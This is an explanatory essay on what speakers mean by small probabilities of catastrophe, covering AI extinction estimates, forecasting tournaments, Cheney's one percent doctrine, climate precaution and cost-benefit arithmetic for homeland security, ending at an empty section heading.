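# Small stated probabilities as claims that a catastrophe is serious enough to act on

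## What can someone mean by a small chance of catastrophe?

People who warn of a catastrophe often put a small percentage on it. Dick Cheney, as US vice president, reportedly told officials to respond to a 1 percent chance of a nuclear-armed al-Qaeda as if it were a certainty. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10 percent.

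A speaker who gives a small percentage for a catastrophe can be estimating how likely it is, or claiming only that the danger deserves attention, or merely that it exists. A listener may naturally take the number as an estimate. A planner can multiply an estimate by the lives at stake, compare it with the estimate for another danger, or average it with a colleague's, but none of these calculations work if the speaker only meant that the danger should be taken seriously.

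### Frequency and degree of belief

A percentage can describe a proportion of cases. The Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives the example of an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones. The probability of drawing a white ball is 40 percent, and anyone can check this by drawing repeatedly. Frequentism is the view that probabilities are proportions of this kind.

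Frequentism has difficulty with events that happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that if a coin is tossed exactly once, its frequency of heads is either 1 or 0, however fair the coin. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted this consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. Actuaries avoid the problem by grouping people with others like them, but a man's chance of reaching 80 then depends on whether they group him with men or with non-smokers.

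Forecasters don't have even that much for human extinction. The AI as Normal Technology essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers the groups of past events they have tried using to estimate the chance of extinction by AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. It rejects them all because none bears on whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

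The other main use of a percentage is to report how confident somebody is. Philosophers usually define this degree of belief in terms of betting. Your degree of belief in an event is 10 percent if you would be equally happy to buy or sell, for 10 pence, a bet that pays £1 if the event happens. Real bets on the end of the world are awkward because a winner couldn't collect, but the definition only requires the price that a person regards as fair.

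People can hold a degree of belief about a one-off event even though it has no frequency. Some philosophers also think that a single situation can have a physical tendency of a certain strength to produce an outcome, as a radium atom has a tendency to decay. The world may have such a tendency toward extinction, but nobody knows how to measure it, so a person who puts a figure on it is still reporting a belief.

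Catastrophes are not the only events that lack a frequency. World Spirit Sock Puppet's *how do we make uncertainty usable* points out that no company can go bankrupt often enough to yield a monthly rate, yet investors still price the risk of bankruptcy. A probability can therefore mean something without a frequency behind it, though the lack of one removes the simplest way to find out what the number is for.

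### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose an engineer says of a dam above a town: "There is a 1 percent chance that it fails in the next ten years."

On the *estimate reading*, she is estimating how likely the failure is, and her figure can be too high or too low. Inspectors who followed 1,000 dams of the same design, age and condition for a decade should see about 10 failures. If they saw 100, or none, she misjudged. A looser standard applies to an event with no such comparison group, where her figure is wrong if it misreports her confidence or if the evidence supports it poorly. Astral Codex Ten argues for reading figures about one-off events this way. "Unlikely" could describe both a 5 percent and a 25 percent chance of people reaching Mars by 2050, and a space agency might plan differently for each, so a percentage expresses the same judgment more precisely. The post extends the argument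 to extinction by AI, while granting that people hold those figures less firmly.

On the *threshold reading*, the engineer claims that the danger is likely enough to require attention or action, whatever the exact probability. A hundred failures among the 1,000 dams would be consistent with her claim, and three might be too, if repairs are cheap and the town is large. She is wrong if the danger does not justify the response, for example because the true chance is one in ten million or because the townspeople moved away years ago. Some organizations openly use 10 percent as such a threshold. According to the trade publication IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks class a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally make mitigation compulsory.

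On the *possibility reading*, she says only that the dam could fail. She could use 1 percent, 3 percent or one in a million to say this, and she is wrong only if failure is impossible, for instance because the operator has drained the reservoir. Some philosophers of probability defend a rule, called regularity, that anything possible should get a probability above zero. A listener who expects speakers to follow this rule will learn little from a small positive number except that the speaker thinks the event is possible. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* uses the same idea to criticize the investor Marc Andreessen, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 0 percent. The essay objects that nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never arisen.

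Possibility can be kept formally separate from likelihood. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a six-sided die of which an observer knows only some faces. If one face certainly shows a star and two certainly do not, the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which the brief calls Belief, and leaves a star possible to degree 4/6, which it calls Plausibility. The difference between the two reflects the observer's ignorance of the other three faces. A single percentage hides that difference, so a listener cannot tell whether someone who says "10 percent" means that the evidence supports a catastrophe to that degree or only that it doesn't rule one out.

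People may also state a number to express worry or to plead for action. AI as Normal Technology calls subjective estimates of extinction "feelings dressed up as numbers" and suggests that a high p(doom), shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable, has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. A contributor to the online discussion *stop talking about p doom* compares p(doom) to the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. In the contributor's view, the clock worked as rhetoric because everyone understood it as a call for politicians to reverse course, and hardly anyone took the minutes as a measurement.

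One statement can serve several of these purposes at once. The engineer may sincerely believe her 1 percent estimate and mention it at a council meeting because she thinks anything above one in a thousand calls for repairs. Even AI as Normal Technology, which argues against using such figures in policy, grants that a 10 percent chance over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority. The wording "above 10 percent" leaves the speaker's purpose unclear. It is true at both 11 and 90 percent, so it suits a speaker who cares mainly about whether the chance passes a threshold, but also one whose honest belief is vague.

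Speaker and listener may also understand the same number differently. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, writes that among people used to such talk, a 20 percent chance of AI killing everyone means something close to "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". Members of the public hear an expert and assume the number comes from a well-understood procedure, like the ones behind rain forecasts and surgery odds. One of Valentine's suggested rewordings, "a small but serious chance", keeps the warning without the estimate. A speaker can also give no number and say that the risk is far too high, which makes only the threshold claim.

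### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

A weather forecaster's record would show whether her numbers work as estimates. If it rains on about a tenth of the days for which she said 10 percent, that number is a good estimate. Forecasting contests make this check formal with rules such as the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

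If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so forecasters could only ever be scored on survival. Suppose the survivors set the penalty by squaring the probability each forecaster gave to extinction. Someone who said 10 percent would get a small penalty of 0.01, and someone who said 0.1 percent would get 0.000001. The lowest number would always score best, whether or not the evidence had favored it.

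Forecasters' results on other questions are a poor guide to what they mean by a small probability. AI as Normal Technology imagines two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other never reports less than 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. A judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the more accurate forecaster come out ahead under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. The example was meant to show that exaggerated small risks go undetected, but it also suggests that it would be almost impossible to distinguish by score between somebody who says "1 percent" for every danger that seems worth mentioning and somebody who estimates each probability.

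Actual results are no more decisive. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The organizers have since checked the 38 of the 172 questions whose outcomes are known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with views on the long-run risks.

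The tournament also used reciprocal scoring, a method meant for questions that nobody can score. As Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), the organizers randomly split skilled forecasters into two teams and each team predicts the other's median answer, so feedback comes in days rather than decades. Participants who predicted others well gave lower estimates themselves. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the figures for extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at predicting others put it at 0.4 percent and the worst fifth at 7 percent; among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. This may be some reason to trust the lower estimates, since the people who gave them plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. But it doesn't show what forecasters mean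 by their numbers, because someone who knows that colleagues say "10 percent" when they mean "serious" will score well by predicting 10 percent.

### What moves the number

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, describe two "silver standards" for assessing judgments that nobody can check against the truth. A good judge gives similar answers to similar cases and distinguishes between different ones. They cite an experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 13 percent of the repeats, the doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points.

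The same approach can help with meaning. Change one feature of the question, and see whether the answer moves as an estimate should.

The probability of a catastrophe depends on the time horizon. If the yearly risk is constant, 10 percent within ten years implies about 1 percent for a single year and 41 percent for fifty. The risk may vary from year to year, but the fifty-year figure cannot be lower than the ten-year one, and a person who says 10 percent for one year, ten years and fifty is probably not estimating the risk carefully. That does not prove that the person has a threshold in mind. Mellers and colleagues include adjusting a probability to the span of time among the skills that superforecasters acquired, which suggests that many sincere forecasters lack it.

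The two readings are easier to tell apart when the outcome changes. If the town is moved away from the dam, the engineer's estimate of failure should stay the same, but her claim that the danger demands action may no longer hold. Extinction is also one way for at least a tenth of humanity to die, so an estimate of its probability must be no higher than the estimate for that wider outcome. A speaker who means "serious enough to act" has no such reason to lower the number for extinction, because a worse outcome deserves attention at a smaller probability. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting, covers harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of 10 percent of the world's population. Harford reports that it puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050.

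Comparisons like these only work if the speaker makes the same background assumptions each time. A figure may drop from 20 percent to 5 only because the speaker has switched from estimating the risk "if we carry on as now" to estimating it "all things considered". In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asks for probabilities that depend on what people do about the danger, and warns that two people with the same number may have wildly different models.

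New evidence should also change an estimate, but this test is weaker than it looks. Each new observation of an asteroid's orbit bears on the chance of impact, so astronomers who started with very different estimates end up near the same figure. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that nothing similar happens with AI. By Bayes's rule, a person's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation was on the pessimistic theory divided by how probable it was on the optimistic one. Another year without disaster is about equally probable on both, so the ratio is close to 1, and someone who began at odds of 1 to 9, or 10 percent, stays there. The same news can even move two careful people in opposite directions. If a new model finds many unknown software flaws, one of them may see evidence that capabilities are outrunning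 control, and the other a warning that will prompt regulators to act. Honest estimators may therefore keep the same number or come to disagree more. A better test is to ask a speaker beforehand which findings would change the figure, and then see whether they do.

The format of a question should not change a person's estimate. Ten percent, one in ten and odds of 1 to 9 are the same quantity, so a person who answers "10 percent" on one form and "one in 10,000" on another was not reporting a settled probability on both. The form may have caused the discrepancy. Karger and colleagues warn that forecasters can't express fine distinctions among very small risks unless the question lets them, and on a scale of whole percentages the smallest answer above zero is 1 percent.

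## What did the one percent doctrine say, and how was it used?

The one percent doctrine is a rule for responding to terrorism that the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Dick Cheney in a 2006 book of that name. If Suskind's account is accurate, Cheney gave a small percentage chance of a catastrophe and told officials how to respond in the same sentence, so it is fairly clear that he meant the number to show that the threat was serious enough to act on.

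### The briefing

In late November 2001 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, briefed Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, in the White House Situation Room. Suskind reports in *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an excerpt from the book in Time magazine, that intelligence suggested Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met a radical Pakistani nuclear scientist around a campfire in Kandahar only weeks before the attacks of September 11. The scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had held a senior post at Pakistan's atomic energy commission and had helped found a group called UTN. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing in the London Review of Books in 2008, adds that a Libyan informant had told the CIA that UTN had earlier approached Libya about building nuclear weapons. The agency had to ask whether UTN had made al-Qaeda the same offer.

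Cheney called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event" and said the United States would have to deal with it in some new way. By the end of the briefing, he had decided that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build or develop a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as ..." Suskind read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*, including what Cheney said next: "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence."

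Suskind's account is the source for the wording of Cheney's remark. Commonweal's reviewer found no indication that Suskind had interviewed Cheney or President George W. Bush, and thought he had relied almost exclusively on Tenet and other CIA sources, who were often at odds with Cheney's office. Former officials also disputed other parts of the book. According to Dawn's *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire N-bomb*, Tenet's memoir confirms the intelligence about the campfire meeting and names a second Pakistani who was there, the nuclear engineer Chaudhri Abdul Majeed. This supports Suskind's account of what prompted the remark, but doesn't confirm the wording, and small changes to the wording affect the meaning. Commonweal's quotation stops at "certainty" and omits "in terms of our response", so Cheney seems to be telling officials what to believe, when in the full version he only tells them how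 to act.

### A bar for suspicion

Nobody in Suskind's account had calculated the 1 percent. Tenet and his briefer described a meeting and the skills of the people involved. Cheney began his sentence with "if" because he was saying how much suspicion would be enough to act on, and he left open whether the actual chance was 1 percent or 40 percent.

The "preponderance of evidence" that Cheney set aside is the usual standard in American civil trials, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. He lowered the threshold from just above 50 percent to 1 percent. Suskind told The American Prospect that the rule made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power. The critic Michiko Kakutani drew the same conclusion from Suskind's book in *Personality, Ideology and Bush's Terror Wars* (2006).

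Cheney's rule is close to a pure case of the threshold reading, because his instruction would have been the same if an analyst had estimated the chance at 3 percent or 30. An estimate of one in a million should have called off the response, but only if somebody produced it and officials listened, and Cheney had just told them that the matter was "not about our analysis". Waldron first paraphrases the rule as acting on "the smallest significant chance", and a few paragraphs later as acting on whatever is possible. One of his readers, Gordon Ross, suggested the name "Zero Per Cent Doctrine". Washington Monthly's blog post *The One Percent Doctrine* complains that nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening. Strictly that is false, since most of the disasters a person can imagine are far less likely, but it fairly describes how the rule would work in practice, because an official can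 rarely show that the chance of a secret plot is below 1 percent.

Cheney's remark was narrower than the doctrine that critics later attacked. He spoke of one group of scientists helping al-Qaeda with a nuclear weapon, and in November 2001 investigators could try to find out whether that was happening. Suskind's paraphrase covers any chance of "the unimaginable coming due", and Washington Monthly extends it to any terrorist event. Suskind argues, though, that the administration itself broadened Cheney's remark.

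Cheney also told officials to respond as they would if they were certain, which left the scale of the response to depend on the danger and the means available. In the Pakistani case, the first response was fairly modest. Within days Tenet flew to Islamabad and pressed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, to arrest the scientists and let Americans take part in questioning them. Musharraf protested that an al-Qaeda bomb was implausible, but he agreed to the arrests. Mahmood later admitted under polygraph testing that he had drawn bomb designs for bin Laden. The response produced more evidence, so analysis plainly continued. Cheney may have meant only that officials should not wait for analysis to finish before acting.

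### From Pakistan to Iraq

Suskind argues that the rule shaped American policy for years, including the decision to invade Iraq in 2003, but he gives it a smaller part in that decision than his book's title suggests. Salon's *License to lie* (2006) reports that people who attended National Security Council briefings told Suskind the war's main purpose was to create a "demonstration model", an example to deter anyone else from acquiring destructive weapons or defying the United States. Suskind writes that the administration fell back on this strategy after realizing that it could not defend the American mainland against every attack.

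In the administration's first week, months before Cheney's remark, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had written about dissuading other countries from challenging the United States. A government that wants to make an example of another country can do so without estimating the probability of a threat. The rule probably mattered more as permission for the war than as a reason for it. If suspicion was enough, officials who already favored the war did not have to prove that Iraq had the weapons or was working with al-Qaeda.

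The same officials still tried hard to get that proof. According to Salon's retelling of the book, the White House summoned Jami Miscik, who ran the CIA's analysis branch, in January 2003 to discuss yet another rewrite of a report on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Miscik had repeatedly rejected the claim that one of the September 11 hijackers had met an Iraqi agent in Prague, and she told Tenet that she would resign rather than go back. Tenet called the White House, shouted, and refused to change the report. Bush's State of the Union speech three weeks later left out the alleged link, but it included claims about uranium and aluminum tubes that people inside the CIA knew to be weak.

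Officials who thought a 1 percent chance justified action should not have needed a stronger case. Parry (2006), in *One Percent Madness*, suggests that policymakers might act on a bare suspicion but still had to win support from a public that expected evidence. Cheney had privately asked officials to act as if they were certain. In August 2002 he publicly told a veterans' organization that "there is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction."

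Whether Iraq met the 1 percent test depends on which event officials had in mind. Waldron thinks that those who sincerely suspected Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance at perhaps one in three or one in five. Parry reports that some intelligence analysts saw a less than 1 percent chance that Saddam Hussein would develop a nuclear bomb and then share it with al-Qaeda, which is much closer to the event Cheney described. An official who wanted to act could cite the first probability while describing the consequences of the second event.

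Critics also point out that the administration did not treat every 1 percent threat as a certainty. Washington Monthly considers this obvious and concludes that the rule was really an excuse for ignoring unwelcome analysis. Parry likewise calls it a "debate-stopping argument" that officials could use when they wanted to act and forget otherwise. Bush had named North Korea and Iran alongside Iraq as an "axis of evil", and there was surely at least a 1 percent chance that each had a dangerous weapons program, yet the United States invaded only Iraq. This is decent evidence that officials did not use the 1 percent threshold to decide which threats to act on. It isn't conclusive, because a government can be certain that a rival has a bomb and still decide that an invasion would be too dangerous. The blogger tristero, in *The One Percent Doctrine*, adds that the administration had ignored much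 stronger warnings of an al-Qaeda attack in the summer of 2001. But that was before Cheney announced the rule, and he may have announced it partly because of that failure.

### Torture, false alarms and the costs of acting

Waldron's first worry is torture. Many opponents of torture allow an exception for the "ticking bomb" case, in which a prisoner knows where a nuclear device is hidden and will reveal it only under torture. The exception depends on the interrogators knowing that the bomb exists and that this prisoner knows where it is. Under Cheney's rule, a small chance of both would be enough. Anyone who accepts both the exception and the rule therefore approves torturing prisoners who almost certainly know nothing. Suskind offers the captive Abu Zubaydah as a real example. He writes that American interrogators realized Abu Zubaydah was mentally ill, used harsh methods on him anyway,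 and then chased every plot he mentioned. John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA, disputed this and said that Abu Zubaydah had provided valuable information.

Waldron also describes how the rule could fill a government's time with false alarms. American officials came to suspect that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of targets in the pixels of digital photographs. They sent soldiers into Grand Central Station at various times in 2003 and raised the national threat level from yellow to orange. According to Waldron, these messages were about as real as the codes that a mentally ill mathematician sees in magazines in the film *A Beautiful Mind*. Responding to any one of these alarms might have been reasonable, but officials who treat every alarm as certain have no way to decide which deserves their soldiers and analysts most.

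The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006) makes a similar point in *Who's Counting*. He grants that a chance well below 1 percent can justify action, since doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases they are very unlikely to catch. But he is frightened by how many threats someone could mistake for a 1 percent threat, combined with the fact that nobody can undo a war. Even if officials judged every probability correctly, about one of a hundred threats with a 1 percent chance each would be real, and the government would respond at full strength to the other ninety-nine.

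He gives three everyday cases. A man in a bar thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a stranger who stared at him will shoot him, so he shoots first. A doctor puts a woman with a sore throat and fatigue on chemotherapy because she might have cancer, and skips the tests because they would take too long. A gambler bets his house on rolling a 12 with two dice because the chance is 1 in 36, or almost 3 percent. Cheney could reply that he was talking about nuclear weapons and that none of these people faces a comparable threat. That reply works for the gambler example, since the gambler isn't trying to avert anything, but it works less well for the doctor example. Cancer would be a catastrophe for the patient, yet the doctor still ought to run the tests first because chemotherapy is dangerous.

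The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, the book Waldron was reviewing, that the doctrine leaves out the downsides of the response. He calls the new dangers that a precaution creates "substitute risks". Waldron applies the idea to Iraq, where a war to remove a possible threat led to tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths and tied down the American military. Parry adds that the invasion gave Iran and North Korea a reason to want nuclear weapons and angered people in Pakistan, which already had them.

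The rule can contradict itself when acting on it risks another catastrophe. Suppose that in early 2003 there was at least a 1 percent chance that invading Iraq would help extremists take control of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. By Cheney's reasoning, officials should have treated that outcome as certain too, and not invaded. The rule would then require them both to invade and not to invade. They could resolve the conflict only through analysis, by comparing the probabilities and the harms. In practice, people seldom notice the conflict. The law professor Ilya Somin, quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Somin and Lambert on the Responsible Use of the Precautionary Principle*, says they apply precaution to the danger they want to prevent and largely ignore the dangers of their own remedy. He uses Cheney as an example.

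Such a low threshold is also easy to exploit. Parry notes that Iraqi exiles who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein only had to supply enough alarming stories to push a suspicion past 1 percent. Al-Qaeda could do the same by boasting, if it wanted to draw American forces into a costly war.

### Why not wait for proof?

There are still good reasons to act on suspicion after a surprise attack. The United States had traditionally responded after a catastrophic act of aggression, and Commonweal's reviewer mentions Pearl Harbor and the invasion of Kuwait. If the act is a nuclear explosion in a city, responding afterward is too late to save the people it killed. The civil-court standard treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, which makes sense in a dispute over money but not when one mistake is to detain two innocent scientists for a few weeks and the other is to lose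 a city. Officials therefore had reason to act at a probability far below 50 percent.

They were also short of time and information. A Washington Monthly post that criticizes the doctrine recalls that in late 2001 al-Qaeda had just attacked, more attacks seemed highly likely, and American intelligence was "scrambling and nearly blind". There were also credible reports that al-Qaeda was working on anthrax and talking to nuclear experts. The post says that the country needed firm action, and that Bush and Cheney did a pretty good job of providing it in the first months. In his memoir, Tenet says he was convinced that bin Laden desperately wanted a nuclear weapon, and describes an attempt by al-Qaeda leaders in Saudi Arabia to buy what he took to be three Russian devices on the black market.

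This defense justifies acting on a low probability, and it fits the arrests in Pakistan well because they were quick and reversible and helped the CIA find out whether the suspicion was true. It is a much weaker justification for an irreversible response, or for continuing to act on suspicion once better information is available. According to Washington Monthly, Bush and Cheney knew far more about the real threat a year after September 11 but had not adjusted their approach.

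When ABC News asked Cheney about his administration's policies on surveillance, interrogation and detention, he said that nobody looking at the situation the morning after September 11 would have bet on the country going so long without another attack (The American Presidency Project, *Interview of the Vice President by Jonathan Karl, ABC News*, 2008). A month later, he told another interviewer that the administration's most important achievement was "something that didn't happen" (The American Presidency Project, *Interview of the Vice President By Jim Lehrer*, 2009). But one would expect more than seven years without another attack either if the policies had worked or if the danger had been smaller than it looked in 2001, so the outcome alone doesn't show which is true.

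### "Doing the Cheney thing" on climate

Both major American parties had largely rejected Cheney's foreign policy by the time he died in November 2025, as Tandon (2025) writes in *Cheney shaped US like no other VP. Until he didn't*. His one percent doctrine lasted longer in arguments about climate change, where it appealed to people who had little else in common with him.

Soon after Suskind's book appeared, Sunstein wrote on his blog that Cheney seemed to be endorsing the precautionary principle, the environmentalists' idea that a society should act against a serious threat before the science is settled. He noted that Al Gore could be making the same argument about the climate, although Gore thought the chance of disaster was well over 1 percent. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman made the same comparison in a December 2009 column, which the Cayman Compass reprinted as *Going Cheney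 on climate*. Friedman wrote that when a problem has even a 1 percent chance of occurring and is irreversible and potentially catastrophic, "I buy insurance." He argued that life could become "a living hell" if climate change was real and Americans did nothing. If they built a clean-power economy and climate change turned out to be a hoax, they would have paid higher energy prices for a while but would have cleaner air and depend less on foreign oil.

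Friedman, like Cheney, used 1 percent as the level at which a person ought to act, not as an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He says in the same column that the odds are a lot higher. But without saying so, he changed the response from treating the catastrophe "as a certainty" to buying insurance, a precaution that he believed was cheap. People buy insurance against losses that probably won't happen, at a price that depends on how likely those losses are. A homeowner who was certain that her house would burn down next week would move out, and no insurer who knew what she knew would sell her a policy.

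The point of dispute became whether the precaution really was cheap. Within days Manzi (2009), in *Tom Friedman Has a Standing Invitation to My Weekly Poker Game*, replied that the insurance analogy fails once somebody puts actual numbers into it. He also accused climate campaigners of first saying that science shows we must cut emissions or die, then retreating to saying that we might die when someone confronts them with the consensus projections. In the terms used here, he accused them of starting with an estimate and falling back on a possibility. Manzi compares the result to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slim chance of God's existence justifies belief because the stakes are infinite. The comparison is a little unfair to Friedman, who did describe what his precaution would cost if the threat proved false.

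Other writers used the rule to accuse conservatives of inconsistency. Grist's *Conservatives on global warming v. conservatives on terrorism* contrasts their support for acting on a 1 percent chance of terrorism with their arguments for doing nothing about warming. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *The one per cent doctrine* (2008) proposed renaming it the "one-percent AND we're on the line" doctrine. Sunstein's *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007) offers a less partisan explanation. He argues that Americans in general weigh costs and benefits intuitively, and that after September 11 vivid memories and outrage made them willing to pay for protection against terrorism. Climate change had no comparable incident, and its worst effects seemed far off. If he is right, the stated probability had little to do with which danger people took seriously.

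In *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters*, the economist Gernot Wagner argues that people should pay more attention to the probability itself. He writes that Cheney was wrong because "One percent isn't certainty", and that he would have been just as wrong to call 1 percent "basically zero". Wagner and Martin Weitzman had calculated about a 10 percent chance that the world would eventually warm by 6 degrees Celsius without a major change of course. They meant this figure as an estimate, unlike Cheney's 1 percent, and Wagner's case for a price on carbon would be weaker if the true figure were 0.1 percent.

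For comparison, Wagner considers strangelets, hypothetical particles that might set off a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. Scientists' upper bounds on the chance that a particle collider triggers such a disaster range from 0.002 percent a year down to 0.0000000002 percent. Wagner would spend more on studying the danger but would not treat it as a certainty. He calls asteroids significantly more likely, but his figures don't establish this for the largest ones. An asteroid 10 kilometers wide hits the Earth about once in 50 to 100 million years, which makes it at least a thousand times less likely in a given year than the highest strangelet bound, though far more likely than the lowest. He still recommends paying for a test of asteroid deflection, which would cost $2 to $3 billion. For a large enough asteroid, the benefit would be the survival of civilization.

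## How likely must a catastrophe be before action is worth its cost?

In *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters*, Wagner supports a test of asteroid deflection but rejects Cheney's response to a much more likely threat. These judgments are consistent because the probability that justifies a precaution depends on what the precaution costs, how well it works and how bad the catastrophe would be.

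Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe over some period and *L* the loss it would cause. The expected loss is *pL*, the average over many periods with the same risk. A precaution that removes a fraction *r* of the probability lowers the expected loss to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, so its expected benefit is the difference, *prL*. If the precaution costs *C*, it is worth buying when *prL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when

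*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

The quantity on the right is the break-even probability.

Suppose that a nuclear explosion in a port would cost $1 trillion, and that either of two precautions would halve the chance of one. Radiation detectors cost $2 billion, so they break even if the chance of an explosion is 0.4 percent. Turning away most foreign cargo costs $200 billion, so it breaks even at 40 percent. An official who puts the chance at 1 percent should buy the detectors but keep accepting the cargo. If a colleague tells her that even a 1 percent chance warrants action, she doesn't know which precaution he means.

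At 1 percent, she should pay at most $5 billion to halve the chance. If she followed Cheney and responded as if the 1 percent were a certainty, she would set *p* at 1 and pay up to $500 billion. His rule multiplies the justified spending by 1/*p*, so it distorts spending most when the threat is least likely. The factor is 100 at 1 percent and 2 at 50 percent.

The official also has to match the probability to the period the precaution covers. If the detectors last ten years, she needs the chance of an explosion within ten years.

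Putting a value on *L* raises moral questions as well as practical ones. Economists often value a life by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Waldron objects in the London Review of Books that a poor person without access to $100,000 won't pay that much to avoid a 10 percent chance of fatal cancer, so by this method the person's life is worth less than $1 million. A lower *L* means a higher break-even probability, so a government using the method would require a danger to be more likely before protecting poor people from it.

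Governments face many threats at once. If there are 100 independent threats with a 1 percent chance each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. An official who ignores them all because each is unlikely will probably see at least one occur. But if each would cost $1 trillion, an official who treats them all as certain would pay up to $50 trillion in total to halve the chance of each, which is more than the American economy produces in a year. At their actual probabilities, halving the chance of each is worth at most $500 billion in total, because the expected loss from all hundred together is $1 trillion.

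### The price of homeland security

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) applied this arithmetic to the security measures the United States added after September 11. They put the extra cost at $75 billion a year, which covers only government spending and leaves out private security, passengers' lost time at airports and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed half the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percent, which they considered generous.

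The car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 might have done $100 million of damage, on a high estimate. For attacks of that size, the break-even figure is $75 billion divided by $45 million, or 1,667. This is the number of attacks that would have to succeed each year without the new spending, or more than four a day. It can't be a probability because it is above 1. Mueller and Stewart repeated the calculation for larger attacks.

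| Loss from one attack | Example | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Times Square bomb, had it worked | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of July 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | about 1 a year |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear explosion in a port | 1 in 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal | 1 in 30 years |

If the new spending stopped one attack on the scale of London's every year, each dollar would buy about three cents of benefit.

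Their use of the 45 percent is a little ambiguous. In places they define the probability of an attack as the probability with the older measures, which have already halved it, but without the new ones. On that definition, new spending that removes 45 of the remaining 50 percentage points removes 90 percent of the smaller risk, and every frequency in the table falls by half. The spending would still have to stop more than two Times Square bombs a day to justify its cost.

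The table also covers each kind of attack separately, though the same spending might stop several. Suppose that without the spending the country would suffer a London-sized attack every year, another September 11 every decade, and a 1 percent chance each year of the explosion at Grand Central. With *r* at 45 percent, the benefits are $2.25 billion, $9 billion and $22.5 billion, a total of about $34 billion, which is less than half the cost. If the annual chance of the nuclear explosion is 3 percent, the total rises to about $79 billion and the spending pays for itself. The verdict therefore depends mainly on whether that chance is 1 or 3 percent, a difference nobody can measure well. Mueller and Stewart answer that people who find a nuclear attack dangerously likely should pay for measures against nuclear terrorism in particular, which would be a better use of money than tens of billions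 of dollars a year in general protection.

If the true probability of the Grand Central explosion is 1 percent a year, the spending loses about $53 billion a year when only that explosion is considered. A planner who follows Cheney's rule and treats the 1 percent as a certainty will calculate a gain of more than $2.1 trillion.

Mueller and Stewart accuse American officials of probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. They cite a scoring system at the Department of Homeland Security. Officials rated a possible target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack together on an 80-point scale, rated the likelihood of an attack on a 20-point scale, and added the two scores. A target that scored 75 for vulnerability and consequences and zero for likelihood would outrank one that scored 50 and 20. Multiplying the scores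 would have given the first target an overall score of zero and removed it from the list.

Insurers had to estimate the chance of a terrorist attack to set their premiums. By 2009 the median premium for terrorism insurance on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, from which Mueller and Stewart infer that insurers put the chance of an attack on the property below one in 30,000 a year. That estimate may be somewhat too low, because the federal government had agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from an attack.

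### Precaution when nobody knows the probability

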